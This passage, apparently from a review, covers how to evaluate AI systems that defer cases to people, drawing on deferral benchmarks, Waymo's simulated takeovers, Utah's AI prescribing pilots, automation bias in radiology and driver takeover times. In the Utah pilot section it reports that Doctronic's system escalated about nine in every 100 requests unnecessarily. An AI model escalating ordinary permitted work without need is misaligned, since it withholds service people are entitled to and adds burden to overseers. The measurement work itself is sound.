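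Choe and colleagues treat each abstention as a missing prediction and set out two conditions for estimating the score. The first is that, among cases with the same input, whether the model abstains is independent of whether it would have been right. This holds when the test data are separate from the training data, because the model has no access to the test labels. The second condition, positivity, is harder to meet. It requires the model to have at least a small chance of answering every kind of input. If a fixed threshold always rejects a certain kind of image, the observed data would be the same whether the model was right on all of those images or none.

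A system can easily ensure positivity by letting the model decide a random 5% of the cases it would normally defer. Each sampled case then represents 20, and the model's accuracy on the sample estimates its accuracy on all the cases it would normally defer. With 200 such cases, the sample is only 10, and if the model's true accuracy is 66%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. With 4,000, the sample is 200 and the standard error falls to about 3 points, small enough to detect a nine-point effect. Choe and colleagues develop more efficient estimators that also use the inputs to predict how well the model would have done.

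Palomba and colleagues call random abstention impractical for deferring systems, and unethical because it would leave some difficult cases to a model that had deferred them. This objection is much stronger for a suspected tumour than for a borderline spam message. It is also weaker near the threshold, where the model and the person should do about equally well, so a patient loses little by going to either. Choe and colleagues argue that a policy may need to require some randomness in safety-critical uses, because otherwise nobody can check the abstentions. If the evaluator can log the model's answer without acting on it, measuring accuracy doesn't require random assignment.

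### When the decision hides the right answer

Logging the model's answers is not enough when the decision determines whether anyone learns the truth. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. If the judge detains someone whom an algorithm would have released, there is no outcome to score the algorithm against. The released defendants are also not a random sample, because judges release the people they consider safer, partly based on things that no dataset records.

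When a bank's model defers a loan application to a reviewer who refuses it, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Even if the bank saved the model's recommendation to approve the loan, it can't tell whether that recommendation was a mistake.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between decision-makers. Some judges release more people than others, so the outcomes of defendants released by a lenient judge give some idea of what would have happened to people whom a strict judge detains. This works best if the judges see similar defendants, and it can't help with defendants whom every judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) treats agreement among experts as a sign that they are correct. That fills in the missing outcomes, but the assumption isn't safe for evaluating deferral, because it counts the fallback as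 right in cases that nobody has checked.

Where neither approach is possible, an evaluator may have to accept a range of possible effects. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses data from a randomised trial of one model to bound the effect of another that has not been tested in a trial. People's response to a model's prediction depends on how much they trust the model, so their decisions under an old model may not predict their decisions under a new one.

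### Simulating the rest of the drive

When a driver takes over from an automated car, the next several seconds of driving the car would have done can't be recorded because they never happen. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo used simulation to estimate what the car would have done whenever an operator took control. The data cover 6.1 million miles that Waymo's automated cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel.

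Engineers gave the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from the moment before the takeover, and let it continue in simulation for a few seconds. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user. An overlap did not always mean there would have been a crash. For example, the simulated car might slow for a pedestrian when the operator had not. The driver behind had no reason to brake in the recording, but probably would have braked if the car ahead had slowed. So when the paths overlapped, the engineers replaced the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how people brake and swerve, and counted a contact only if the two still touched.

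More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact, so the number of takeovers is a poor measure of how many crashes the operators prevented. The rare exceptions still changed the safety record considerably. The cars had 20 contacts on the road, including minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. The simulations added 27 and made two of the real ones more severe. Waymo counted those two as simulated, so it reported 47 events, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Five of the eight most serious events, those with enough force to set off an airbag, were simulated.

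Schwall and colleagues ran the software version that was in the car at the time. The latest version would have looked better partly because engineers had used these same takeovers to improve it, which is like tuning a threshold on the test data.

The Waymo team acknowledges that its method could miss real crashes as well as predict false ones. One source of error is that the engineers applied the model of human reactions only after they found an overlap, so it could remove a contact but never add one. If the recorded paths stayed apart, the simulation could not show another driver reacting badly to the automated car's different movements. Each simulation also gave a single result instead of a probability. In one nighttime event, the simulated Waymo car stopped for a car coming the wrong way down the road. The other car hit it at 29 mph because the team assumed that the other driver was too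 impaired or tired to swerve. A different assumption could have prevented the simulated crash.

The operators who took over were also unusually good fallbacks. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness, and their only task was to watch the road and the car. The number of crashes they prevented is therefore a poor guide to how many an ordinary owner would prevent.

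### Auditing the cases the system keeps

So far the missing decision has mostly been the model's, but for cases the model keeps, it is the person's, and a reviewer can supply it by checking a sample. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that in October 2026 the state approved an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments, with three stages of physician review. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health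 also allows the company to give anonymised patient data to state-vetted auditors for statistical checks.

The first stage can detect common mistakes but not rare ones. Even if physicians approve all 100 patients' prescriptions, the true rate of objectionable prescriptions could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. In another Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before monthly random checks begin. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass Legion's first stage about one time in eight.

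An audit of kept cases can't reveal unnecessary handoffs. Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions, had physicians assess both kept cases and handoffs. The system proposed a renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reported. Physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious. Out of every 100 requests, then, the system was too ready to renew in about six or seven and escalated about nine unnecessarily. The state's AI office welcomed the caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

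These percentages measure agreement with a physician, not whether patients did well. The physicians also judged the proposed renewals using information the AI had gathered, so if it had failed to ask about a side effect, they might have agreed with an unsafe renewal. A stricter audit would have a second physician interview some patients without seeing the AI's notes or recommendation. That would cost more per case, and the sample would probably have to be smaller. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. If those checks cover only renewals, the state will no longer be able to tell whether the system is escalating too often.

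## How well do people do on the cases they are handed?

To work out how deferral affects the deferred cases, an evaluator needs to know how accurate the fallback is on exactly those cases. Researchers who design deferral systems have mostly used a simulated expert's decision, or a label someone gave the case earlier, in place of the person's actual decision.

### Who plays the human in a benchmark

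*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proposed a way to train the model and the trigger together, and tested it with several kinds of stand-in for human experts. On the CIFAR-10 images, one stand-in was a rule that always labeled images from the first k of the ten classes correctly and picked at random among all ten classes for the rest. With k = 5, this rule labels 55% of images correctly. On a set of tweets, another stand-in gave the correct label 75% or 90% of the time, depending on whether the tweet appeared to be in African-American English, and otherwise picked at random among three labels. Including random picks that happened to be correct, its accuracy was about 83% or 93%.

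A synthetic expert is useful for testing a training method because researchers know exactly where the expert is strong and can check whether the trigger finds those cases. With k = 5 and only 2,000 training images, Mozannar and Sontag's method reached 70.1% system accuracy, against 62.3% for a method that estimates the model's and the expert's confidence separately. But the synthetic expert is equally accurate on clear and blurred pictures of the same class, so it can't show how people would do on images that confuse the model.

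Labels from real people are more informative. The CIFAR10H dataset records the answers of about 50 crowd workers for each CIFAR-10 test image. Mozannar and Sontag drew one answer per image at random to simulate an average annotator, who was right on 95.2% of images overall, 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses. These labels reflect that some images are harder than others, but they can't show how the same workers would have done if they had seen only deferred images, or if they had known that a model had passed the images on.

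*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) compared deferral methods on seven datasets and formally described the human as a "fixed predictor", who gives the same answer to a case however the case reaches them. Two of the datasets used synthetic experts, and three used human labels collected separately from the correct answers. In the other two, the "human" was one annotator picked at random from the group whose consensus defined the correct answer, which makes people look slightly better than they are. Palomba and colleagues did the same with their galaxy images in 2025.

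Paying people to label cases for a deferral study doesn't solve the problem if they label the deferred cases like any others. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) point out in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* that an earlier team trained and tested a deferral system with crowd workers who didn't know which cases the system had deferred or what the model had predicted.

### Cases that are hard for both

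A photograph that is too dark for a model is often too dark for a person, so a trigger that picks out the model's difficult cases will often pick out people's difficult cases too. People's average accuracy would then overestimate their accuracy on deferred cases. It would be a fair estimate if their errors were unrelated to the model's.

Mozannar and Sontag's results with the crowd workers' labels show this. They don't report the workers' accuracy on deferred images, but it can be calculated from the whole system's accuracy, the coverage and the classifier's accuracy on kept images. The figures below are approximate because the published ones are averages over ten random splits of the data.

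| Training method | Share of images deferred | System accuracy | Annotator's accuracy on deferred images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, with estimated expert labels | 48% | 96.3% | 93.2% |
| Joint training in two steps | 39% | 96.0% | 92.8% |
| Separate confidence estimates | 21% | 95.1% | 91.2% |

The annotator's error rate is 4.8% over all images and about 8.8% on the fifth of images that the last method defers. An evaluator who used the average would therefore underestimate the annotator's error rate on the deferred images by almost half. The system that uses this method is no more accurate than the annotator alone (95.2%), but it needs only a fifth of the labour.

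The average is more misleading for some triggers than for others. Mozannar and colleagues varied a training setting that controls how much their system adapts to the person. People were least accurate on deferred cases when the setting made the system behave like ordinary selective prediction, which hands over the cases the model is least sure of. A trigger that considers people's strengths can avoid handing over some of the cases that are hard for both the person and the model.

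Hard cases also take longer. Bondi and colleagues estimate that a person needs five to ten seconds for a difficult wildlife photograph and one second for an easy one. Averages over all cases would therefore understate both the labour and the errors on hard cases.

### A different mix of cases

Deferred cases usually have a different share of positives from the full workload, and this alone can change a person's accuracy. Suppose a reader catches 70% of positive cases and correctly clears 95% of negative ones. If 5% of all cases are positive, the reader is right on 93.8% of the full workload. If half of the deferred cases are positive, the same reader is right on 82.5% of those, even though no case has become harder.

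In the wildlife data that Bondi and colleagues used, about three in ten images contained an animal, but 46% of the deferred images did. In the Norwegian screening data discussed earlier, sending radiologists only the more suspicious half of the mammograms would roughly double the rate of detectable cancer among those they read, from 0.6% to 1.2%.

People may also search differently when the mix of cases changes. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In remarks quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School, applied this to breast screening. If 0.4% of women screened have cancer and an AI system removes half of the exams without removing any cancers, prevalence among the remaining exams is still only 0.8%. Wolfe wondered whether radiologists would behave as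 if it were much higher.

Radiologists' beliefs about how common cancer is among the women on the list could affect how many they recall. Suppose a radiologist sees a feature that is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. At a prevalence of 0.4%, the chance of cancer is 3.9%, and at 0.8% it is 7.5%. A radiologist who believed that 5% of the women on the list had cancer would put the chance at 34% and might recall many women unnecessarily. Even 7.5% may be too high, because if the AI used the same feature to select the exams, the feature will also be common among the healthy women on the list.

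Some triggers lower prevalence instead. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts break a platform's rules, and a filter correctly removes the 300 most blatant and sends everything else to moderators. Only 200 of the remaining 9,700 posts, or 2.1%, break the rules, compared with 5% before. The prevalence effect suggests that moderators would miss a larger share of the violations because they are rarer, and the remaining violations are also subtler. Measuring moderators on the original mix of posts would not reveal either problem.

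### Giving people the deferred cases

Bondi and colleagues gave people images that a model had deferred. The images came from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label photographs from motion-triggered cameras, and the task was to say whether an animal was present. On a balanced set of images, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. The trigger deferred images whose model scores fell in a middle range, about 1% of all images.

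The team recruited 198 people online, trained them with explained examples, and showed each of them 80 deferred images. The team chose the 80 images so that the model was right on exactly half, and randomly assigned 20 to each of four conditions: no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
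| No message | 58.4% |
| Deferral note only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | about 56% (calculated) |
| Both | about 59% (calculated) |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Showing people the deferral note raised accuracy by three percentage points on average, and showing them the prediction lowered it by 2.4. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but they didn't record how long people took, so this explanation is untested.

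Participants' errors were strongly related to the model's. Without seeing a prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images that the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had misclassified. They therefore did no better than chance on the images where the model most needed help. Seeing the model's prediction lowered their accuracy on those images by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, and raised it by only 5.1 points on the images that the model had right. Participants already agreed with most of the model's correct predictions, so there were fewer answers for those predictions to change.

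On this sample, participants who saw no message beat the model by 8.4 points, but the sample understates the model's accuracy. The model was right on 57.7% of all the test images it deferred. If we weight participants' two accuracy figures to match, they would be right on about 60%, so deferral would gain about two points per handoff. The deferral note might add a few more. An evaluator who used the volunteers' average accuracy of 96.1% would have expected a gain of 38 points.

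The volunteers and the paid participants were different people, so part of the drop from 96% to 60% may come from a difference in skill. The two Serengeti wildlife experts who took the same test also did better with the deferral note, though the pattern across conditions differed slightly. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact results to carry over to other datasets or to people with other levels of expertise.

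Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) report a more favourable result in *Human-AI Collaboration*. Their experiment had 196 participants, almost the same number as Bondi and colleagues' experiment. People performed better and were more satisfied with the task when an AI model delegated cases to them. Hemmer and colleagues attribute both improvements to self-efficacy, meaning people's belief that they can do the task well. Unlike in the wildlife experiment, the overall finding was the same whether or not people knew about the delegation.

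The two results are compatible because a delegating model can choose cases that suit people, whereas Bondi and colleagues selected images so that the model would fail on half of them. For the same reason, people's higher scores under delegation do not measure the effect of deferral on the deferred cases. People can score higher because they are working better or because they have received easier cases. To separate these explanations, evaluators need to know how accurate the model and other people are on the same delegated cases.

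### Should the model's opinion come with the case?

In principle, a person who uses the model's prediction correctly can't do worse on average for seeing it, so hiding it from whoever takes over the case seems wasteful. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether radiologists use such predictions correctly.

Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with or without an AI system's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under all four combinations, in sessions at least two weeks apart. For each X-ray, the radiologists gave the probability that a condition was present and said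 whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the averaged judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI's predictions ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did. Radiologists who saw the predictions moved their own estimates closer to the AI's, reducing the average gap by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. It rose when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. It fell when the AI was unsure, and those are the cases that triggers based on model confidence hand over.

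To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two opinions. It uses odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

**log-odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading.**

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. A radiologist who combined the opinions perfectly would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own (d = 1), and would judge the AI's evidence in light of what they had already seen on the X-ray. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own.

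Giving the AI too little weight would limit the benefit of its predictions but wouldn't by itself make radiologists do worse. The harm comes from also treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both are based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 60% because of a shadow on the image, and the AI says 30%. On its own, 30% looks like evidence for the condition because it is well above the base rate. But if the AI has assessed the same shadow and found it less suspicious, the radiologist should probably lower the 60% estimate, whereas someone who treated the prediction as independent evidence would raise it.

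Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this mistake would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those, seeing the AI's prediction increased the gap between the radiologist's probability and the expert panel's verdict by 0.042, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 52.4%, radiologists would move in the right direction but could go too far, and the gap grew by 0.032. In the remaining 25.1%, it shrank by 0.095. Weighted by frequency, these changes nearly cancel out, so radiologists' average accuracy can stay the same even though they clearly respond to the prediction.

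The team then worked out who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the prediction. If radiologists combined the information perfectly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who can see the prediction. The team therefore recommends assigning most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, unless training can correct the mistakes radiologists make in combining the information.

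This policy is a calculation based on how radiologists read ordinary mixed lists. None of them read a list of cases the AI had deferred, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such a list could change how difficult radiologists expect the cases to be. The reference standard is also expert opinion rather than a confirmed diagnosis, although the main findings held under several other ways of constructing it. Even so, both the radiologists and the wildlife participants did worse when they saw the prediction of a model that was unsure or wrong.

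### When the AI overlooks a cancer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It is compatible with the finding that radiologists give the AI too little weight, because people can underuse good advice on average and still follow bad advice in particular cases.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Median sensitivity on these fell from 71% to 39%, so the typical reader found ten of the 14 without AI and five or six with it. Eye-tracking also showed that readers made slightly fewer fixations per second on these mammograms with AI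 (0.44) than without it (0.47).

The readers did better on 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, clearing 39% of them with AI and 21% without. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI placed three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked an area as suspicious unaided, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, in which case even false marks can give readers useful information.

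When an AI hands over a case, showing no output can influence the person as much as showing a warning. If a screening system defers a mammogram and displays no marks on it, the radiologist may read the clean image as reassurance even though the system was uncertain. Labeling the case only as "uncertain" would avoid giving that impression.

The drop is unlikely to be the same size in routine screening. Two-thirds of the women in the test had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening, and the AI was wrong about nearly half of the cases. The readers always worked without the AI first, so the study can't fully separate the AI's effect from changes between sessions. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the researchers tested only one company's product and that the readers had little experience working with AI.

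Experience with mammograms offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports an earlier experiment in which radiologists at all levels of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced rated 45.5% correctly and the least experienced 19.8%. A hospital that sends deferred cases to junior staff should therefore be especially careful about showing them the AI's prediction.

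One possible compromise is to let people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a proposal for this kind of unaided first reading, along with training focused on cases where the person and the AI disagree. People still get to see the AI's prediction, and an evaluator could use their recorded judgments to measure its effect. They may still combine the two opinions incorrectly.

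### What people can add

People can be worth consulting even if they are less accurate than the model overall, provided they are right on enough of the cases it gets wrong. Gupta and co-authors (2019) found that people and an AI together could classify more accurately than the AI alone, but only when the AI chose which cases to delegate. In that arrangement, even people who performed poorly improved the AI's results. When people chose what to delegate to the AI, the combination did not beat the AI alone, because they were bad at judging which cases they could handle. People's average accuracy is therefore not a reliable reason to reject or trust them as a fallback.

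The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues were also more accurate than the AI on the cases where its predictions were uncertain, even though most of them were less accurate overall. Among patients with similar AI predictions, unaided radiologists gave higher probabilities to those who had a condition than to those who didn't, so they had noticed something that wasn't reflected in the AI's predictions. The best possible combination of the two would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone outperformed 78%.

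Access to the patient's clinical history, which the X-ray does not show, reduced radiologists' average error by 4%. A persistent cough, for instance, makes it more likely that a cloudy area in the lung is pus from an infection and less likely that it is blood from a cancer. The expert panel had also seen the history, so part of the improvement may only reflect closer agreement between people with the same information. The result still suggests that a hospital may gain more by sending the patient's notes with a deferred X-ray than by sending the AI's prediction. A benchmark that gives the person and the model only the same image does not measure this advantage.

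A trigger can also give people more time for each case. Bondi and colleagues estimate that a trigger would reduce the images needing review from about 109,000 a month to 1,000, which one person could review in less than three hours at ten seconds each. At a minute each, the review would still take only about 17 hours. The extra time might help people spot an animal on the horizon, but not one that the camera failed to capture. To measure how much it helps, a conservation team would need to vary the time people spend on the same deferred images. Fatigue and the other demands on people's day would affect whether they could keep up that level of care.

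## How long does a driver need to take over, and how well do they drive afterwards?

Unlike someone reviewing a deferred image, a driver who takes over from an automated car has to understand the traffic, choose a response and carry it out before the car reaches the situation its software can't handle. The driver's chance of error therefore depends on how much warning the car gives and what the driver was doing beforehand. Estimating the fallback's error rate from the driver's ordinary driving record would leave out both factors.

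### From the request to stable control

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in even if the car gives no warning. At Level 3, the driver may do something else, such as read, but must resume control when the car issues a takeover request. The time budget is the time between that request and the moment the automation reaches a situation it can't handle, such as a stationary car ahead or the end of the lane markings.

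After the request, the driver looks up, puts down whatever they are holding, moves their hands and feet to the controls, decides whether to brake or steer, and makes a first input. Researchers time several of these steps separately. The most common measure is takeover time, which runs from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first intervention. Many researchers count an intervention once the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10%. Others use different thresholds, so two studies can report different times for the same behaviour. Takeover time does not measure when the driver is steering steadily again, which happens much later.

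### What affects takeover time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. Each is an average over many drivers, not a single takeover as some later papers describe it, so individual times must have varied at least as widely.

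The longest and shortest mean takeover times come from very different tasks. The longest is from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. The shortest, 0.87 seconds, is from one where people only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
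|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Driver able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

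The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of traffic is the least certain, because *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links heavier traffic to shorter takeover times.

A handheld device adds a lot to takeover time because the driver has to put it down and move their arms to the wheel, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, another meta-analysis, also finds longer takeover times after activities that occupy the hands or block the view of the road.

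The effect of the time budget has a different explanation. Drivers who have more time check their mirrors and adjust their position before they act. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, list the results of an experiment by Wu and colleagues that tried four budgets:

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left after the first input |
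|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers with a 15-second budget made their first input a second later than those with three seconds, but they had 11 more seconds to finish the manoeuvre. A longer takeover time therefore does not always mean a worse handover.

### First takeovers and missing responses

Drivers were one second faster, on average, the second time they took over. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people under several conditions, so many published averages include takeovers by people who had just practised.

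Suppose each participant in an experiment takes over nine times, and only the first takeover is slower, by one second. The average takeover time will be 0.89 seconds shorter than the first. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 25 metres in that time. An owner of an automated car who gets an urgent request once in several months probably responds more like a participant on the first trial than on the ninth.

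Zhang and colleagues also note that participants sometimes failed to respond at all, and that the reported mean takeover times left them out. If 98 drivers take over in an average of 2.7 seconds and two hit the obstacle without touching the controls, the study reports a mean of 2.7 seconds. This is the same selection problem as measuring a classifier's accuracy only on the cases it keeps. The time budget also limits the longest response a study can record, so an experiment that allows three seconds before a collision cannot record a takeover time of five seconds.

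### Why the average is a poor time budget

If a car gave drivers exactly the average takeover time, many would not yet have responded when it ran out. Takeover times are also right-skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers talking on the phone took an average of 3.66 seconds to respond to an urgent request in dense traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. If individual times follow a log-normal curve, a common right-skewed shape, 43% of these drivers would need more than 3.66 seconds to make their first input, and 5% would need more than 6.0 seconds.

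Many experiments use a seven-second budget. Under the same assumption, only 1.7% of the drivers would not have responded when it ran out, but about a third would have less than three seconds left to brake or change lanes. With a ten-second budget, the share with less than three seconds left would fall to 1.7%, provided the drivers responded as quickly as before.

The spread of takeover times tends to grow with the average. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. Adding a fixed margin to the mean therefore protects a smaller share of drivers in the conditions that slow people down. A two-second margin covers two standard deviations if the standard deviation is one second, but only one if it is two seconds.

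Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget, because crashes may come from extremely rare responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep. Researchers would need far more than 4,556 participants to measure the response time that only one driver in 100,000 exceeds.

Takeover times vary much more when nothing is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) criticised designers' reliance on mean and median times. They asked 26 people to resume control in ordinary situations, after reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Some of the slowest could probably have acted sooner in an emergency, but the result is still relevant to planned handovers, such as at a motorway exit, where a car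 can easily alert the driver well in advance.

### How much time should the car allow?

In their review, Liang and colleagues propose setting the budget separately for each takeover:

**time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.**

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first input. It has to cover the braking or lane change and should leave some time to spare so that the driver doesn't feel rushed. In a seven-second budget, a driver who responds after three seconds and needs three more to change lanes has one second to spare. A driver who responds after five seconds has only two seconds for the same lane change, and may have to brake or swerve sharply.

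Liang and colleagues also suggest that takeover quality follows an inverted U as the time budget grows. Very short budgets lead to panicked reactions or collisions. Quality improves as drivers get more time, then gradually declines because a very early request is inefficient and drivers may dismiss it as a false alarm. This curve is a proposal that nobody has yet fitted to data. It is also not evidence that long warnings cause crashes, because their measure of quality combines safety with comfort and efficiency, and the team expects safety to stay high beyond the peak.

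There is good evidence for the rising side of the curve, but less for the falling side. The review lists 11 experiments with their recommended budgets, which range from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or an even longer one, so those experiments could not have found a downturn. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. By contrast, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes an experiment in which drivers were most satisfied with seven seconds and paid more attention to their other task when they had nine.

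The review estimates a suitable buffer by subtracting takeover times from recommended budgets in ten of the experiments. The average buffer is 6.00 seconds and the average takeover time is 2.65, so most of the budget falls after the driver's first input. Without one experiment that recommended a 15-second budget, the average buffer would be about 5.3 seconds.

Liang and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology. Fifty-seven drivers each took over nine times at 100 km/h, seven seconds before they would have hit a crash site ahead. The safest and most comfortable takeovers had a buffer of about five to six seconds, meaning that the driver responded within one or two. The researchers didn't assign these buffers, so the drivers who responded quickly may have been more skilled or may have faced easier traffic. The experiment therefore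 can't show that a slow driver would do equally well with a longer budget, or whether a ten-second buffer would be better or worse, because no buffer could exceed seven seconds.

### How well people drive just after taking over

Zhang and colleagues point to experiments in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Hard braking may avoid the obstacle but still endanger the car behind. An evaluator therefore has to measure what the driver does after the first input to count the risk that a handover adds.

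The Delft team measured the hardest braking, the largest steering angle and the minimum time to collision, which is how close, in seconds, the car came to hitting something at its current speed. They tested traffic densities of 0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre. All three measures worsened in denser traffic, even though the budget was always seven seconds. Drivers also reported more risk and less satisfaction. A harder memory task before the request shortened the minimum time to collision but had no clear effect on braking or steering. A budget that is comfortable on an empty road may therefore be too short in dense traffic.

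*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) searched 8,446 articles and combined 51 experiments from 48 of them. Drivers took over less well when they had been doing something else, especially something that used the same abilities as driving, such as looking at a screen. Giving them extra information during the takeover had no effect. The evidence that shorter time budgets impaired performance was weak, although Zhang and colleagues had found that time budgets clearly affected takeover time.

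Inconsistent measurement may be part of the reason. The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes and no agreed standard. A driver who brakes hard may score well on safety, by keeping a long time to collision, but badly on comfort. A study that reports safety and one that reports comfort can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour.

Crash rates depend heavily on the experiment, though they seem easier to interpret. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator papers and found fewer crashes and shorter takeover times in simpler experiments, where the simulator was basic and drivers had no other task. A manufacturer could therefore get a low crash rate by choosing an easy test. Comparisons within one experiment are more useful. In an experiment by Li and colleagues,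 crashes were less likely when more time remained at the driver's first input.

### How long steering takes to settle

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) tracked drivers' steering and gaze for a minute after the automation switched off. The 37 drivers in the analysis used a simulator with a 70 mph motorway. The automation switched off after every six minutes on one drive, and on another when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. The driver then had to drive for a minute before the automation resumed.

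On both drives, people made few steering corrections for about ten seconds, then a burst of large ones over the next 10 to 15 seconds. Their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds. An evaluation that stops at the first input, two or three seconds after the request, would miss almost all of this period.

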